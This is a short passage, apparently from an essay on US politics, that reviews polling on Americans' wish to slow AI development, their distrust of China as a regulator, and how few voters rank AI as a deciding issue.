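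CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI down but not to stop it. This is more encouraging for the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July than for Sanders, whose bill begins with an immediate pause. Distrust of China is also an obstacle to his treaty. In March 2025, 73% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans told Pew that they distrusted China to regulate AI effectively. Voters who distrust China may still want a treaty with it, as many Americans did with the Soviet Union, but they will want inspectors to check that China complies.

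Few voters seem likely to choose a candidate because of AI. In Jain's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. While 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, 25% thought so but didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So around two-thirds of the voters who named AI don't think it is likely to kill everyone, and a candidate who wants their support may do better to talk about jobs or data centres.
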